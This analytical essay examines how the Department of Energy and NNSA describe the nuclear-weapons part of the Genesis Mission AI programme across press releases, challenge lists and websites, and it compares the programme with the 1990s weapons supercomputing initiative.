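On 1 December NNSA issued a request for information, which federal agencies use to ask companies what they could supply before offering a contract. NNSA wrote in the accompanying press release that its part of the mission included "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" as well as better nonproliferation work. It asked for ideas on building and running AI on classified systems, preparing data, improving models, and working with partners. It also hoped to join companies and universities in developing "self-improving AI models" for physics and engineering.

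NNSA had a practical reason to be frank, because AI developers and cloud providers could hardly offer useful help without knowing what their help was for. It was also frank in public, since the release appeared on DOE's website ten weeks before the list of challenges and about half a year before Scoles's article.

Williams wrote that Genesis gave NNSA "a clear mandate", but Trump's order only partly supports that claim. In it, Trump seeks to strengthen national security and involve the production plants, but he doesn't ask for faster weapons development. NNSA, or someone above it, turned the general aim of strengthening national security into the specific aim of developing weapons faster.

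An undated page on the Department of Energy website describes uses for AI at every stage of a weapon's life, from new materials to inspections of finished warheads, and suggests that AI could "drastically reduce the time to field a new weapon system". The whole page is about AI and national security, so its readers were presumably looking for the National Nuclear Security Administration's work.

In January 2026 NNSA also got its own head of Genesis, Charles Ball. Williams announced the appointment at the Nuclear Deterrence Summit, a trade conference for the weapons complex (Salem, 2026, *Charles Ball appointed head of AI, Genesis Mission at NNSA*). NNSA would probably have needed its own leader even if the military part of the mission were small, because by law its staff answer to their administrator and the energy secretary, not to other DOE officials. Darío Gil, who directs the mission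 as a whole, therefore can't give orders to a weapons programme.

### The February announcement

DOE announced its 26 challenges on 12 February in a release written for the press and for researchers who might take part. The release's main text uses "national security" several times but never mentions warheads, weapons or deterrence, and only one of its nine examples is an NNSA challenge.

Williams was more direct. He spoke of using AI for missions "from modernizing our nuclear deterrent to safeguarding critical infrastructure", but DOE put his statement below the end of the release, under "Additional quotes for media". His statement went further than DOE's launch release because modernising covers new warheads as well as the upkeep of old ones.

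The quotation's position is weak evidence that DOE wanted to hide it. DOE put the quotation from Alex Fitzsimmons, the acting head of the energy side, in the same place, and the two officials quoted in the main text, Gil and Kratsios, were leading the mission. The choice of examples matters more, because DOE could have picked any of the 26. Readers who followed the release's link to the full list would have found the weapons work easily, since DOE wrote openly there about delivering new weapons, but the release gave them little reason to expect it.

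### Williams and the "dark side"

NNSA also chooses milder words when it writes for a wide audience. In June 2026 it presented its test vehicle, Aires Tide, as the "first tangible demonstration" of the mission's platform. The vehicle exists to help develop nuclear weapons, but in the announcement NNSA wrote of "national security solutions" and of keeping human judgment at the centre, and didn't use the word "weapon".

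Williams was less careful six days later, on a panel at an Amazon Web Services event in Washington. Describing the mission's two halves, he said that Gil and others were working to get industry involved in the scientific project, while his own job was "to run the dark side of that".

In context, the remark was probably a joke about secrecy. According to FedScoop, Williams went on to say he was making sure NNSA protected its assets and kept pace with the best tools in industry. The agency had announced its classified cloud with Amazon that day. FedScoop paraphrases the first half of the sentence, so the exact meaning of "that" is uncertain, but nothing else in its report suggests he was admitting to a hidden purpose. He was also speaking on stage in front of reporters.

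The remark shows that the head of NNSA sees Genesis as one project with an open side and a secret one. He was equally plain about the secret side's purpose, telling the same audience that NNSA is "a fantastic science organization" and an heir of the Manhattan Project but has to deliver something the armed forces can use. He wanted the "nuclear weapons enterprise" to move faster, according to GovCIO's *NNSA Chief Warns AI Race Demands Government Move Faster*.

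### A more explicit list in July

The White House left weapons out of its launch announcement but included them when it expanded the mission on 22 July. Its new release gave 18 examples of challenges, three of them from NNSA. In one of these, the White House promised to speed up the design, testing and certification of "conventional and nuclear weapon components". The other two were on weapon materials and on tracing nuclear material. Emil Michael, the Department of War's head of research, said his department's work on AI would support "the American warfighter".

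The White House still introduced the challenges as covering health care, energy, infrastructure, manufacturing and affordability, and did not mention defence. Kratsios spoke to the House science committee the same day. MeriTalk's account of the hearing lists almost the same fields, but with national security in place of affordability.

Comparing the examples with the full lists gives a rough measure of how far officials played down NNSA's work:

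| Text | Examples given | Examples from NNSA | NNSA's share of the full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE's announcement of the challenges, February | 9 | 1 (11%) | 31% |
| White House announcement, July | 18 | 3 (17%) | 18% |
| DOE's public website for the mission | 9 | None identified | 31% until July, then 18% |

In February, DOE gave NNSA about a third of the space that its share of the list would suggest, while the White House's selection in July was almost exactly proportional. There are so few examples that adding or removing one would change the percentages considerably, but the difference between the two announcements is large.

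The revised list is also more explicit than the first, and one of its titles contains the word "weapon". In that entry, the Department of Energy promises to cut the time it takes to develop weapon components and systems "from years to months". In another, it hopes to create "a more responsive nuclear weapons enterprise" and change how rival powers judge their chances. Yet the document's preface describes the mission as a way to "transform scientific discovery" and mentions protecting Americans from threats only at the end.

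### Award news and websites

DOE's announcements of research awards are almost entirely about civilian science. The examples in the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) are nuclear energy, critical minerals, chip design and fusion. DOE names national security as one of the projects' three general aims but gives no weapons example. This description of the awards is accurate, because the competition left out all of NNSA's challenges and DOE had no weapons project to cite. But a reader who knew the mission only from its awards would get a false impression of the whole.

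The October release's description of the mission's purpose is harder to defend because it leaves out energy and national security, which the Department of Energy had included eleven months earlier. In October, the department wrote that Trump had launched Genesis to speed up discovery and strengthen American leadership in "science, medicine, and technology". The October awards all came from the Office of Science, so the release's writer may have been thinking only of that office's work.

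DOE's websites best show how it wants the public to see the mission, because they aren't tied to one announcement. In the version of the mission page last changed in September 2026, DOE promises breakthroughs in "energy dominance, discovery science, and national security". The news items further down the page are about quantum computers, open AI models and contributions from companies. In a later version, DOE kept the three aims but replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence", a change that federal agencies were making under a White House order, according to GovCIO.

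The separate public website has a section headed "National Security" with three examples, none of which mentions nuclear weapons. One is about replacing scarce minerals, and another describes materials "vital to defense and industry". In the third, engineers and digital twins share a "continuous feedback loop between design, sensors, and fabrication". This description could apply to civilian manufacturing, but it also closely resembles NNSA's plan to connect warhead designers with the plants. The Department of Energy also tells visitors that Genesis is "AI for discovery, not automation", although in the revised list it wants AI to automate much of the routine work of designing weapons.

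By contrast, DOE has been open with researchers about NNSA's part in the computing platform. In its March slides, the Department of Energy (2026) named NNSA as one of the groups building the platform. In an April fact sheet, the department described combining the data, models, experiments and "production" of both organisations. Neither document was secret, but few people outside the field would read them.

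Scientists seem to worry more about money than about weapons. In a November interview with Zhang for a science-policy audience, Gil described an "Internet of Science" and rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

### Science as the public face

In Scientific American, Scoles suggests that science is the public face of a programme with a large military part, which is one of at least three ways to read these texts. Her best evidence is that the same institutions describe the work differently to different people. NNSA told AI companies about faster weapons development but left the word "weapon" out of its news about Aires Tide. DOE wrote about new weapons in its February list but not in the main text of the announcement. Even the national security section of its public website is about things most people would find harmless.

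This supports her claim that most public descriptions stress science. The website is especially strong evidence because DOE used a section that could have mentioned the stockpile to discuss minerals and manufacturing. If the department thought of weapons as just another part of the mission, it could easily have made one of the nine examples about them.

The evidence doesn't show why officials made these choices. They may have wanted to avoid controversy, or to attract university scientists who would rather not be associated with weapons. They may also have thought fusion and new medicines would interest more people. Internal instructions about what to stress could settle the question, but DOE has published none. DOE did publish the list on which Scoles based her article, which a department trying to deceive the public would be unlikely to do.

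### National security as one of three declared aims

DOE says Genesis has always had three purposes, including national security, and the record supports this. The department named the nuclear stockpile on the first day, and nearly every general description since then has included national security. The word "security" is in the name of the American Science and Security Platform. NNSA announced its weapons aim within a week, and DOE published the relevant challenges within three months.

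On this view, Scoles reported something DOE had already said. DOE does not have to open every press release with warheads, just as it does not have to open with the waste tanks it will spend decades emptying. An announcement about awards to universities should be about what the universities will do.

The breadth of the phrase "national security" weakens this defence. DOE has used it to cover imported minerals, advanced factories, computer chips and nuclear warheads. Someone told that the mission will strengthen national security can't tell whether this means more American lithium or a new warhead. DOE has therefore been open that the mission has a security aim, but much less open with the general public about what that aim includes.

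### A programme for everything DOE does

The think tank IFP sees Genesis as "more than an AI-for-science initiative" and as an attempt to put AI into everything DOE does, including permits, operations and paperwork. DOE took most of the challenges from projects its laboratories were already running, so they reflect the department's range of work, from particle physics and power plants to waste cleanup and warheads. IFP thinks the mission has too many goals to have a clear focus, and that DOE can't easily explain what it is for.

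IFP lists "deploying more and better nuclear weapons" among the mission's goals, alongside better water forecasts and cheaper housing. IFP inferred the word "more", since DOE's February list includes faster production but no target number of warheads. Otherwise, the phrase describes the weapons aim more clearly than any DOE press release about the mission.

IFP's categories also show how varied NNSA's work is. IFP lists five of the eight NNSA challenges under national security, the one on weapons experiments under basic science, and the one on safety reviews under cost reduction. The old archive has its own category. These labels obscure the purpose of the work but describe the tasks fairly well, since an AI system that drafts safety documents does much the same job in a weapons plant as in a reactor.

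This reading explains the differences between the texts without assuming a plan to mislead. Each office writes about the work it funds, which is science for the Office of Science and weapons for NNSA. The reading fits the request for information, the award releases and the separate leaders well. It fits the public website less well, because DOE was describing the whole mission there and still left out weapons. It also became less accurate in July, when other agencies added their own challenges.

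NNSA had 52 percent of DOE's budget in 2026 but only 31 percent of the first challenges. A list that reflected everything DOE does might include more weapons work, but a list of research problems needn't match the budget, much of which pays for buildings and production.

### Weapons supercomputers in the 1990s

DOE has combined weapons work and open science in one computing programme before. In the mid-1990s it began the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, which built the supercomputers for stockpile stewardship.

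The initiative also funded research centres at five universities, starting in 1997. Their scientists worked on unclassified problems that needed physics and software similar to those used in weapons work. At the University of Chicago, for example, they simulated exploding stars, and astrophysicists elsewhere later used their code. The weapons laboratories gained better methods and a supply of young specialists they might hire. DOE could truthfully promote the research on stars, although it funded that research to support its weapons work.

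The 1990s initiative produced real scientific results while serving a military purpose, which makes the same mixture in Genesis look ordinary. But the weapons programme funded that initiative and stated its purpose from the start, so an outsider could tell from the budget what the computers were mainly for. In Genesis, the Office of Science pays for most of the open platform and NNSA can adapt the software for its own use, so the budget doesn't show whether weapons designers will use a particular tool.
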